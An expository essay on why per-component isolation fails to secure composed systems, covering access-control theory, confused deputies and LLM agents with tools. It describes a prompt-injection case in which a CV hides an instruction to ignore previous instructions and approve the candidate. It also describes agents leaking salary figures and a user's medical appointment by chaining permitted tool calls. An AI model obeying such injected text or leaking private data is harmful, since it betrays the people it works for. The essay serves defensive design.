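# Why Isolating Permission Domains Does Not Make Composed Software Safe

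## Permission domains, composition and the argument against relying on isolation

Most software is assembled from components, such as programs, apps, services, plug-ins and tools, that are built and reviewed separately. Designers usually secure it one component at a time, giving each component only the operations and resources it needs for its job. That set is the component's permission domain. A weather app, for example, might have the right to use the network and the phone's location but not to open the photo library. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defined a domain as the set of objects that a principal (any party to which the system grants rights) can currently access directly. Because a permission domain covers only direct access, it leaves out everything a component can bring about through other components, which is often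 a good deal more.

Isolation enforces the limits of a component's permission domain. Android's official documentation page *Application Sandbox* describes how this works for phone apps. Android assigns every app its own user ID and runs it in its own process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, then treats two apps much as a shared Unix computer treats two people with separate accounts. If app A tries to read app B's data or dial the phone without permission, the kernel blocks it because A's user ID lacks the necessary rights. The check happens below the app's own code, so it works the same way whatever language the app is written in.

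Apps would be of limited use if they could never exchange anything, and Android gives them ways to do it. One is the content provider, an interface through which an app shares selected data with another app. Composition means running components together so that one can call another or use its output.

A policy states which effects are forbidden. Some policies apply to a single component, such as a rule that an app must not read the contacts list. Others apply to the whole system, such as a rule that customer records must not leave the company. Reviewers mostly test components against the first kind of policy, but the system's owner usually worries about the second. Passing the component tests does not show that the whole system meets its policies.

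### What isolation achieves

The case for isolation assumes that some component will fail. A web server has to parse requests from anyone on the internet, so attackers can probe its parser for bugs. If the parser shares a permission domain with the server's secret cryptographic keys, one exploitable bug can expose them. Running the parser in its own domain limits an attacker who exploits the same bug to what the parser could already access.

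This arrangement is a sandbox, which protects the system from a suspect part. A safebox does the reverse, protecting a trusted part, such as the keys, from everything else. Both terms come from *SoK* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024), a review of 211 research efforts and 61 mainstream systems that divide a program into compartments. Compartments of either sort can enforce three properties. Integrity means code in one domain cannot write outside it, confidentiality means it cannot read outside it, and availability means it cannot stop other domains from running normally. Integrity has to come first because the other two are hard to provide without it.

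These benefits are substantial, and they cover accidents as well as attacks. Isolation can still fail. Android's engineers do not call their sandbox invulnerable, and an attacker who compromises the kernel can generally break out of it. Such failures are a separate problem, because the argument against relying on isolation assumes that it works perfectly and that no component ever reaches past its boundary.

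Even then, the three properties concern only what a component can do across its boundary without permission, not what it legitimately passes across. Lefeuvre and colleagues call the checking of that traffic "interface safety" and count it among the key problems of the field. On Android, for example, apps could once make their files readable by every other app on the device. This led to leaks and to confused-deputy vulnerabilities, in which one party induces a program with legitimate rights to misuse them. Android 9 ended the practice for apps built for that version or later. The sandbox had not malfunctioned, since apps had the right to publish their own files.

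Only what Saltzer and Schroeder called complete isolation would close this gap by itself. It divides a system into compartments "between which no flow of information or control is possible", which rules out composition. Their glossary defines confinement separately, as letting a borrowed program work on data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. So even in 1975 they distinguished controlling who can access data from controlling where the data go afterwards.

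### Agents and their tools

AI agents have made the question pressing again. An agent is a system in which a language model decides at run time which tools to call and in what order. The tools are ordinary components, such as a file reader, a search engine, a database or an email client. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans, decides whether to call a tool, receives the result and takes it into account on the next turn. One tool's output can therefore affect what the model sends to the next tool.

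Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data. Anthropic's announcement of the standard, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, presented isolation as a problem to solve, since even the most sophisticated models were "constrained by their isolation from data". By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, and the company's directory for its Claude models listed over 950 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools and data through the protocol. Someone who reviews one of those servers has little chance of knowing which others an agent will use alongside it.

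Agents also have their own weakness, prompt injection, in which the model follows text in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to ignore previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may comply because current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. An attacker can use this to steer an agent into a harmful sequence of calls, but such sequences can also arise without an attacker.

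### The salary spreadsheet

The example comes from Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, which proposes a system for enforcing rules over whole chains of calls. A company asks an agent to prepare an executive summary. The agent has four tools and uses each of them once:

- `read_file` opens a salary spreadsheet.
- `fetch_url` fetches industry benchmarks from the web.
- `summarize` condenses the two into a short text.
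- `send_email` sends the text to a distribution list.

The company's rules permit every one of these calls. The agent may read the spreadsheet to prepare the summary, and it may write to the list because summaries go there. But the salary figures were for internal use only, and they are now in an outbound message. No tool malfunctioned, and nobody set out to steal anything. Jiang and colleagues use the term "permission laundering" for this pattern, in which restricted data pass through a series of permitted steps and end up somewhere they should never have reached.

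Stricter isolation of the tools would not have prevented the leak. Even if each tool ran in a flawless sandbox, with the file reader unable to access the network and the email tool unable to open files, the file reader would still return text to the agent and the email tool would still send the text the agent supplied, as both are meant to do. The summarising step also makes the leak harder to detect, because the agent sends a new paragraph that need not share a sentence with the spreadsheet, so a scan of outgoing mail for the original file would find nothing.

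Doshi and colleagues give a second, more everyday case. A calendar agent can list events, change them and send email. Its user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent asks whether to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the colleagues concerned and mentions what the appointment is for. The user approved the change of time, but the harm came from the wording of the email. A person who approves calls one by one can miss the same harms as an automatic check.

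### The argument

Both cases fit one argument, which has four premises.

1. Review shows that each component stays within its own policy.
2. Some harms need several components, none of which could cause the harm alone.
3. Composition lets one component's output reach another.
4. No component's check covers the joint effect.

Therefore, passing every review does not establish that the whole is safe.

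The first premise assumes that reviews miss nothing. Real reviews do miss things, but the argument would apply even to a company whose tools had no defects. The second premise is clear in the salary case. A file reader that cannot send data outside the company leaks nothing by itself, and an email tool that never receives salary data cannot leak it. *Safety is Non-Compositional*, a paper from March 2026, formalizes the point as a theorem about sets of abilities. It concludes that checking components one by one before joining them cannot formally guarantee that the resulting system is safe.

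Complete isolation makes the third premise false, but it also makes the task impossible, because the email tool cannot send a summary if nothing can pass to it from the file reader.

The fourth premise is the one most open to dispute. The company could have prevented the leak by forbidding the email tool to send anything outside the firm, but that rule would also have blocked every legitimate message to a customer. To allow those messages and still hold back the salaries, the check has to depend on where the text came from. The email tool receives only the text, so information about its source has to be passed along from the file reader, and the check then involves more than one component. The premise is therefore a claim about how people usually divide up the work of review. Where a blunt rule on one component is acceptable, the premise is false and the argument does not apply.

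Let P₁, …, Pₙ be the policies of the *n* components and P the policy of the whole system. Review establishes that each component satisfies its own policy. To conclude that the system satisfies P, we also need to know that any components which separately satisfy P₁ to Pₙ will satisfy P when they run together. This premise is true and provable for some policies and some ways of connecting components, but reviewing the components one at a time does not establish it.

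Advocates of isolation largely accept this. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents become safer when designers enforce boundaries structurally instead of relying on instructions in a prompt. But they also observe that a single call may look harmless while the full sequence is unsafe. Any remaining disagreement is partly about what "isolation" means. They use the word broadly, for the separation of user inputs, tools, execution, messages between agents and outside content. A rule about what may flow from the file reader to the email tool could count as isolation in that sense, but not in the narrower sense of keeping each component inside its permission domain.

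The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends isolation to limit the damage when an agent fails. It also warns that security risks often emerge from interactions between components, and calls traditional component-level analysis "insufficient". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists unsafe interactions between safe components as a central research challenge. The problem is widely acknowledged but has not been solved in general.

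The argument shows only that isolating permission domains does not guarantee safety, not that composed software is usually unsafe. If everyone on the distribution list had been entitled to see the salaries, the same four tools could have made the same four calls without breaking any rule. The reviews would have had the same results in either case, so the company cannot tell from them whether the calls break a rule.

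## Abilities that are harmless apart and harmful together

The salary leak required a combination of abilities, none of them harmful alone. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Cosimo Spera of Minerva CQ represents cases like this in a small formal model that contains only a list of abilities and a list of rules by which some abilities lead to others, leaving out timing and intentions. The model is enough to prove that two safe parts can make an unsafe whole, and to test a given set of parts by computer.

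### The rules and the proof

Each rule has the form "if all of S are present, T becomes available", where S and T are sets of abilities. One of Spera's examples is a travel system that can book a flight only once it has both an optimised price and a visa clearance. Spera calls these abilities "capabilities", but that word has an older, narrower meaning in computer security, so "ability" is less ambiguous.

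The closure of a set A of abilities, written cl(A), is everything a system that starts with A can eventually obtain. We compute it by applying every rule whose preconditions are already in the set, adding the results, and repeating until no rule adds anything new. Formally, cl(A) is the smallest set that contains A and that the rules cannot enlarge. If the policy forbids a set F of outcomes, A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing in F.

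The proof needs only three elements. Call them u₁, u₂ and f. Let f be forbidden, and let the only rule be that u₁ and u₂ together make f available. Then:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe, because the rule also needs u₂.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, which is safe because the rule also needs u₁.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

The union of two safe sets of abilities can be unsafe. If one component holds u₁ and another holds u₂, a reviewer who examines each separately will correctly pass both, but the pair will still break the policy.

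If A is a subset of B, then cl(A) is a subset of cl(B), because every rule that fires from A also fires from B. So if B is safe, every subset of B is safe. An owner who has checked an agent with ten tools can remove any of them without checking again, but needs to check again before adding an eleventh, even if that tool is safe by itself.

This reassurance depends on the model's rules, which can require that an ability be present but not that one be absent. Real systems often contain protective parts, such as a filter that strips salary figures from outgoing mail. Removing the filter makes the system less safe, but these rules cannot express that. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) proves that, in this model, adding abilities to an unsafe set never makes it safe. The model also assumes that a system keeps every ability it obtains, so it cannot represent a permission that expires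 after an hour.

### Running the check

The salary case fits into three rules. The agent starts with the abilities *read*, *summarise* and *email*.

- R1: *read* makes *figures* available, meaning that the agent now holds the salary figures.
- R2: *figures* and *summarise* together make *summary* available.
- R3: *summary* and *email* together make *leak* available, which the policy forbids.

Spera's algorithm gives each rule a counter that starts at the number of the rule's preconditions. It takes abilities one at a time from a list and, for each one, lowers the counter of every rule that needs it. When a counter reaches zero, the rule fires and the algorithm adds its results to the list.

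| Ability processed | R1 | R2 | R3 | Newly available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 2 | 2 | |
| *read* | 0 | 2 | 2 | *figures* |
| *summarise* | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| *email* | 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| *figures* | 0 | 0 | 1 | *summary* |
| *summary* | 0 | 0 | 0 | *leak* |
| *leak* | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The list is now empty and the closure contains *leak*, so the starting set is unsafe. With n abilities, m rules and at most k preconditions per rule, the procedure's running time grows only in proportion to n + mk, because each ability joins the list at most once and each counter falls at most k times.

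The reviewer also doesn't have to try different orders of calls, because the closure covers every order an agent could choose. Spera proves that some sequence of rule firings reaches a goal exactly when the goal is in the closure. This result is a version of a 1976 theorem by van Emden and Kowalski about Horn clauses, which are logical statements of the form "if p and q, then r".

But the answer is reliable only if the list of rules is complete. If we remove *summarise* and run the algorithm again, the closure is *read*, *email* and *figures*, with no *leak*, so an agent with only a file reader and an email tool counts as safe. It is not safe, because it could paste the raw figures into a message. The list lacked a fourth rule, that *figures* and *email* together make *leak* available. With that rule added, *read* and *email* are a forbidden combination, because the pair is unsafe although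 each is safe without the other. The algorithm ran correctly both times, but whoever wrote the rules had overlooked a way for the tools to interact. The same oversight lets a harmful combination through an ordinary review.

Updating the model takes less work than building it. A new rule can change the closure only if all its preconditions are already in it, in which case the algorithm adds the rule's results and continues from there. A new tool may add several rules and abilities, which someone has to write down.

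### Components that contribute links

Spera makes a stronger claim about the three-element case: "No pairwise graph model can represent—or detect—this." In an ordinary directed graph, an arrow from one node to another means that having the first is enough to get the second, so the graph cannot express a rule that requires two preconditions together.

Whether that is right depends on what the components contribute. It is right if the arrows are fixed and each component contributes only starting nodes. Anything reachable from A ∪ B can then be reached from a single starting node in A or B, so cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B). If neither closure contains anything forbidden, the closure of the union does not either. The paper's remark on this point relies on the fact that cl(A ∪ B) includes cl(A) ∪ cl(B), but that is true of every closure, including the one in the counterexample, so it cannot be why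 the claim holds.

When components contribute arrows to the graph, two components can be harmless apart and harmful together even if every arrow has a single precondition, as in a pairwise graph. Suppose a secret is stored on a disk. One component copies it into an agent's memory, which adds the arrow secret → memory. Another sends whatever is in memory over the network, which adds memory → network. Neither component alone can get the secret from the disk to the network, but installing both creates a complete path.

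A tool is often more naturally described as an arrow. A file reader moves data from a disk to an agent, and an email tool moves text from the agent to a recipient. The example can still be put in Spera's form by treating each installed tool as an ability, so that the secret and the file reader together put the secret in memory. Under either description, the harm requires two things together, which can be the two preconditions of one rule or the two halves of a path. When they are halves of a path, a plain data-flow diagram is enough to find the problem, provided it shows all the components.

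Gong and Qian (1993), in *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, had already studied the second kind, in access-control systems that are each secure until administrators connect them. Their example is a company merger. In a research organisation, Alice supervises Bob and can read his files, but he cannot read hers. In the corporation that buys it, Diana is secretary to Charles, a vice president, and can read his files. After the merger, it seems natural to let Charles read Alice's project files. Suppose someone also lets Bob read Diana's files. Either new permission would be harmless alone, but together they let Bob reach Alice's project files through Diana and then Charles.

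Under one definition, a connection between systems is secure if any access that a system allowed before remains possible, and any access that it denied between its own members remains impossible, even by indirect routes. A program can easily check this by tracing every chain of access in the joined system and comparing the result with what each system originally allowed. The time this takes grows at most with the cube of the number of users.

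Repairing the system by removing some of the new permissions, while keeping as many as possible, is harder. Gong and Qian prove this problem NP-complete, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof uses a simple setting, in which each user owns one file and can at most read someone else's, so the problem is no easier in richer systems. A quick alternative is to add permissions one at a time and reject any that breaks a requirement. The result is always secure, but accepting one permission early may rule out two others that would have been more useful. There may also be no single best answer. In one of Gong and Qian's examples, either of two new permissions is secure alone but the two together are not, so secure sets of permissions, like Spera's safe sets of abilities, are not closed under union.

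Security also depends on how the systems are connected. If they form a star, with one master system in the middle, or more generally a tree, the whole is secure exactly when every pair of neighbours is secure. Administrators can therefore check each pair separately and add new systems over time. If the connections form a ring, the whole can be insecure even when every pair is secure, because a chain of access can leave a system through one neighbour and return through another.

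This theorem does not rule out the salary leak, even though an agent surrounded by its tools is a star, because it protects only the rules that each system has for its own members. The company's ban was on sending the file reader's data to the email tool's recipients, and the data and the recipients belong to different points of the star. Neither the pair of agent and file reader nor the pair of agent and email tool contains both.

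A related problem, called a cascade vulnerability, arises in networks of computers that handle classified data. According to *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000), it lets an opponent pass data improperly across a network of individually accredited systems by defeating several weaker systems in turn, rather than one strong enough to be trusted with that flow. When secrecy levels form a simple ranking, the paper gives a detection method whose running time grows only in proportion to the numbers of computers and links. As with the merger, finding the dangerous path takes little computation for anyone with a map of the whole network.

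### Two claims that fail

*Safety is Non-Compositional* surrounds its central theorem with many further results, and two of them conflict with the counterexample or with the definitions.

The first concerns how many new abilities a system gains when it adds a set B to its existing set A. Spera defines this gain as f(B) = |cl(A ∪ B)| − |cl(A)|, where the bars count elements, and states that f is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns. Adding an item to a larger collection never gains more than adding it to a smaller one.

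The counterexample refutes this because its returns increase. Adding u₁ or u₂ alone to the empty set gains one element, but adding both gains three, because together they also yield f. The gain from adding u₂ is therefore one when u₁ is absent and two when it is present.

The gain function cannot be submodular in any system that shows the failure the paper describes. Take any two closed sets C and D, meaning sets that the rules cannot enlarge. Their intersection is also closed, since the results of any rule that fires inside it lie in both C and D. Submodularity would then require |C| + |D| ≥ |cl(C ∪ D)| + |C ∩ D|. But |C| + |D| equals |C ∪ D| + |C ∩ D|, so cl(C ∪ D) could be no larger than C ∪ D. Combining two closed sets would therefore never produce anything new, which contradicts the central theorem.

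Spera infers from submodularity that someone who repeatedly picks the ability with the largest immediate gain will reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible total. This guarantee fails when abilities unlock others only in combination. Suppose that u₁ and u₂ do nothing separately but together unlock 100 further abilities, while d₁ and d₂ each unlock one. With two picks, the greedy method takes d₁ and d₂ and gains four abilities, counting the picks themselves. Picking u₁ and u₂ would have gained 102. An auditor who used the greedy method to look for powerful additions would miss the pairs that matter most. *Safety as Computation* (2026), a later paper on the same framework, repeats the submodularity claim.

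The second claim concerns forbidden combinations, which Spera calls minimal unsafe sets. A set is minimally unsafe if its closure contains something forbidden and removing any one element from the set makes it safe. Spera states that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete. If that were so, a polynomial-time method would exist only if P = NP.

But the definition gives a polynomial-time method. We first compute cl(B) and check that it contains something forbidden. Then, for each element of B, we check that the closure of the others contains nothing forbidden. Smaller subsets need no testing because each lies inside a set already found safe. The method takes |B| + 1 runs of a fast algorithm, or eleven for a set of ten abilities.

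Spera's mistake is in the problem used to derive the hardness. That problem asks whether a given set shares an element with every set in a family, but would not if any of its elements were removed. The same method of removing one element at a time solves it. *Capability Safety as Datalog* repeats the hardness claim and credits it to the same earlier work on families of sets. *Coatom Enumeration in Hypergraph Horn Functions* (2026) addresses a closely related question, whether a closed set is as large as possible without containing every element. It gives a test that needs at most one more closure computation than there are elements. Finding such a set that leaves out at most k elements, however, is NP-complete.

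The number of forbidden combinations can grow exponentially. For example, if an agent can complete each of 20 stages with either of two tools, and completing all 20 causes harm, the system has 40 tools and 41 rules, one for each tool and one for the harm. Every way of choosing one tool per stage is a separate forbidden combination, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, forbidden combinations.

A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled abilities include some forbidden combination. Spera proposes listing all these combinations in advance and checking each new group against the list. The list may be far too long to write down, but the check does not need it, since a single closure computation on the pooled abilities gives the same answer. The combinations are still useful for explaining a failure or for designing rules, such as a ban on one ability from each. A quick way to find one is to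 start with an unsafe set, try removing each ability once, and leave it out whenever the rest remains unsafe.

### Is the theorem trivial?

An engineer may object that everybody already knows harmless things can be dangerous together, as some chemicals are when mixed, and that a theorem with a three-line proof adds nothing. Spera's later paper *Capability Safety as Datalog* gives this objection some support. It restates the theorem in Datalog, a simple language of logical rules, where the entire proof is the single rule "p₁ and p₂ imply q".

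Spera replies that the result matters because it rules out any guarantee that rests on checking components alone. Spera also points out that the counterexample is as small as possible, cites the tools built on the model, and calls a map of the abilities an agent can safely acquire the first paper's "primary deliverable". The Datalog paper adds that the known resemblance between such rules and logical clauses does not by itself carry over the closure or the forbidden combinations.

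The first part of the reply is sound, because one counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim, and a short one is easier to check than a long one. The point about Datalog is weaker. The first paper had already noted that cl(A) is exactly what the corresponding logical clauses produce, so translating between the two is largely renaming.

Spera's claim to priority is also narrow, covering only the first formal proof "in the capability-composition setting". More than thirty years earlier, Gong and Qian had proved results about secure systems that become insecure when joined. A counterexample also cannot show how often such combinations occur, so Spera studies that separately by counting joint dependencies in benchmark runs.

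### What can be decided in advance

The closure check is quick because the list of abilities is finite and fixed. But in a working computer system, programs create new files and accounts, and users grant each other rights and revoke them. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether anyone could still tell in advance that a right will never reach someone who shouldn't have it.

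Their model is a table called an access matrix, with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands change the table. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed series of steps, which can add or delete a right or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give another user the right to read it.

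The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, run from a given starting table, can put a particular right into a cell that did not have it. The answer will often be yes for innocent reasons, because owners give rights away on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest first deleting the trusted subjects from the table, then asking whether the remaining subjects could spread the right on their own.

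No algorithm can answer this correctly for every system. The proof builds a set of commands that simulates a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. One more right marks where the machine is reading and what state it is in. For each instruction, commands check for the required state and symbol, then replace them. When the machine moves past the end of the tape used so far, a command creates a new subject.

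The right that stands for the machine's final state enters the table exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide in general whether a Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can decide in general whether the right will leak. Each command in the construction has only two or three tests and a handful of changes and can be inspected by eye, so all the difficulty comes from the sequences the commands can form.

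People can still prove particular systems safe. Harrison and colleagues write that the result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, but they have to work on restricted or individual cases. Restrictions do not always help much. If no command can create anything, safety becomes decidable, but deciding it is still as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If every command performs only one step, safety is also decidable, but no single command can both create a file and record its owner.

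The original proof for that last case has a flaw that textbooks repeated for decades. It assumes that commands which delete things can be ignored when looking for a leak. Tripunitara and Li point out in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that this assumption fails under the 1976 definition, because a right that is deleted and then restored counts as entering a cell that lacked it a moment before. They repair this flaw and a second error about leaks to one particular object, so the main theorem still holds. They also show that the question remains undecidable under several more natural definitions of safety.

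In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, also from 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system for which the question can be answered quickly. They had noticed that "secure" systems were repeatedly broken within hours, and blamed the way simple protection mechanisms "may potentially interact in extremely complex ways". So they used a fixed set of commands instead of allowing arbitrary ones. Their system became known as the take-grant model.

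Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes it as a graph. Its nodes are subjects, which can act, and objects, which cannot. An arrow from x to y carries the rights that x has over y, and two of the possible rights are special:

- Take: if x has the take right over y, x can copy for itself any right that y has over something else.
- Grant: if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x has over something else.
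- Create: a subject can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up rights that it has over another node.

When all the nodes are subjects, p can get a right over q if and only if some subject already has that right and a path of take and grant arrows connects that subject to p. If p needs several rights, different subjects can supply them. A program can test this in time proportional to the size of the graph. If the graph also contains passive objects, the path must meet extra conditions, but the test is just as fast.

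Rights can move between subjects in either direction, whichever way the arrows point. Suppose a has only the grant right over c, and c has a right over b that a lacks. Grant lets a give rights to c but not take them from c. However, a can create a new node d, with take and grant rights over it, and give c the grant right over d. Then c can grant its right over b to d, and a can take that right from d, a node that did not exist when anyone reviewed the system.

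The take-grant model lets subjects create any number of nodes, and safety in it is still decidable, so unlimited creation alone does not make safety undecidable. Harrison and colleagues also allowed arbitrary commands, which let them build a Turing machine. The take-grant model's fast answer applies only to systems that follow its four rules or something close to them. A designer who adds one command of a different kind can no longer rely on the theorem.

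The basic test is also cautious because it assumes that every subject will cooperate. Snyder shows how to calculate the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to reach p, which he calls the size of the conspiracy. This number has no upper limit, since one family of graphs needs n + 2 conspirators for every n. A leak that needs twelve independent components is presumably less urgent than one that needs two, although the difference matters little if an attacker controls all twelve.

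Snyder defines theft as a subject p obtaining a right that none of its original holders grants to anyone. If p lacks the right, theft is possible exactly when p can get the take right over one of the holders. Under this definition, a holder can contribute to the theft. In one of Snyder's examples, the holder has to grant p a different right, which p then uses to obtain the right it lacked. Snyder still counts this as theft because the holder "could be duped into participating".

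## Permission, authority and the confused deputy

Harrison, Snyder and their colleagues studied which components can obtain a right. But a component can often cause an effect without obtaining the right to it, by asking another component that already has that right. Permission is what a component may do directly, while authority is everything it can cause to happen, including through other components.

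*Permity* (Nicol, 2026) proposed a single word to cover both permission and authority. Alan Karp then gave two examples on a mailing list for capability researchers in August 2026. In the first, object A has permission to call object B, which responds by updating a database. A has no permission to write to the database, but it has the authority to make that update. In the second, only an administrator and a web server have permission to read the file that holds a home page. The web server sends the file's contents to anyone who requests the page, so every visitor has the authority to see them. Someone who looked only at permissions might miss this and think the file was a safe place for secrets.

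A table of rights shows all of a component's permissions, but the component's authority also depends on how other components behave. As Karp points out, authority can therefore change while permissions stay the same. If B's developers release a version that also updates a second database, A's authority grows even though nobody has changed A. A reviewer who had already approved A would have no reason to review it again.

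People usually want some of this indirect authority. A home page, for example, is there for visitors to see. Rob Meijer compared it to lending someone a car. The borrower can drive his pregnant wife to hospital, as the owner intended, but can also drive into a canal, which the owner did not intend and could not rule out. In the same discussion, Mark Miller described the confused deputy as one of many bugs in which a participant has more authority than intended.

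Miller had defined both terms informally in his dissertation, *Robust Composition* (2006), which begins with the problem that separately written programs, composed to cooperate, may instead interfere destructively. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues proposed formal definitions for a small programming language in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016). Matt Rice objected on the mailing list that the word "authority" suggests somebody authorised the effect, which is wrong for a confused deputy. Miller thinks the words are fine and the distinction itself is hard to teach. He compared it to the distinction between heat and temperature, which people long treated as one thing, so their theories kept contradicting themselves.

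### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy named the confused deputy in *The Confused Deputy*, a short article from 1988. It tells what Hardy calls a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. A compiler translates other programs into a form the machine can run.

1. Users ran the compiler from a directory called SYSX. They could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
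2. Tymshare's staff wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they made the compiler record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
3. SYSX also held BILL, the file of billing information.
4. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
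5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had its license and agreed. The debugging output overwrote the billing information.

The user had no permission to write to BILL but had the authority to destroy it through the compiler, even though every part of the system followed its rules.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having both the rights of the user who ran it and the license from Tymshare. Its programmers meant it to use the license for statistics and the user's rights for debugging output, but a request to open a file contained only the file's name. The compiler "had no way of expressing these intents", so the operating system approved any request that either the license or the user's rights allowed.

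Hardy considers three ways the compiler could check the output file's name before writing to it, and finds problems with each. It could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but that directory did not exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate access to it. It could refuse to write to BILL, but BILL was not the only sensitive file there, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Even STAT needed protection from users who might name it as their output file.

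The code for debugging output was correct until somebody granted the license for an unrelated purpose, without changing that code. To foresee the problem, that person would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote to a file.

Tymshare's repair was a new system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing which of its two sets of rights to use for a request. If the compiler had asked to open BILL with the user's rights, the operating system would have refused. But some applications soon needed more than two sets of rights, and some rights had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file had meanwhile grown to include fourteen "ands" and "ors". New exceptions created security holes in programs that had been secure, and new restrictions broke others that had worked. This is good evidence that the repair was awkward to extend, but not proof that every such repair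 must fail. Hardy leaves it as an exercise for the reader to show that access lists do not solve the problem.

### Joining the name to the right

The license is an example of ambient authority, meaning rights that apply automatically to whatever a program names. A program can have such rights because of who is running it or, as here, because of which program it is. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares ambient authority to a world of doors without keys, in which a door opens by itself for anyone deemed worthy. Ordinary Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file by name and presents no credentials.

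A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler permanently holds a capability for STAT. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler uses its own capability to write statistics and the user's to write debugging output, so it no longer needs a license for the whole directory.

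The attack then fails at its first step, because a user who cannot write to BILL has no capability for that file and so cannot pass one to the compiler. Knowing the file's name does not help, because the compiler no longer accepts names. The compiler also does not need a list of sensitive files, because the user's request includes the right to carry it out.

Hardy later worked on KeyKOS, an operating system built on this principle. He reports that capability systems were usually smaller than comparable systems based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. He gives no measurements, and his employer built KeyKOS.

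### Are capabilities just access lists turned sideways?

Many computer scientists have thought that capabilities add nothing new. Storing the access matrix, Harrison and colleagues' table of rights, by column gives each file an access control list of the subjects that may use it. Storing it by row gives each subject a list of what it may use, which looks like a list of capabilities. Both versions contain the same information, so the two approaches seem equivalent.

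Miller and colleagues reply that the table shows the rights at only one moment. Systems with identical tables can have different rules for changing them, and those rules determine who can obtain which rights later. The take-grant model supports this, because its fast safety test depends entirely on its four rules.

Miller and colleagues also point out that an access control list belongs to a file and refers to subjects, while a capability belongs to a subject and refers to a file. With an access control list, the subject needs a separate way to refer to the file, usually a name that anyone can write down. A capability can serve as both the name and the right, a property they call "no designation without authority". No system of access control lists can have this property, because it keeps names separate from rights.

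Access control lists and capability systems also differ in two ways that come from usual practice, not from the table itself. Access control lists have to identify subjects, so they work best with a stable set of them, such as user accounts. Capability systems usually treat every running copy of a program as a separate subject, so a user can start a program with only a few of the user's own rights. The second difference is that anyone who may edit an access control list can usually edit all of it, whereas the holder of a capability manages only the capabilities it has. A designer could in principle build access control lists for individual running programs, although the authors knew of no system that did.

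Removing ambient authority is not quite enough to prevent the compiler's mistake. A program might hold separate rights for separate purposes but try each one until one works, and so could again use the wrong right. If a name always comes with its right, that mistake cannot arise in the same way. According to Miller and colleagues, the common attack in which a malicious party names a resource it should not access "simply cannot occur". They add that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs.

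The same paper answers two other objections. The first is that capabilities spread without control, because anyone who has one can pass it on. In the object-capability model, which the paper says describes nearly all real capability systems, Alice can give Bob a capability for Carol only if she already has capabilities for both of them. If no path connects two groups of objects, passing capabilities cannot create one.

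The second objection, that nobody can take a capability back, is literally true. But Alice can give Bob a capability for an intermediary that forwards his messages to Carol, and stop the forwarding when she wants to end his access. Bob then still has permission to send messages to the intermediary but no longer has any authority over Carol.

### Which attacks capabilities prevent

Rajani, Garg and Rezk tested these claims mathematically in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). They defined a small programming language in which every piece of code runs on behalf of some party and every memory location has an owner. The parties have ranks, though some pairs may not be comparable. Code may write to a location only if the party it runs for ranks at least as high as the location's owner.

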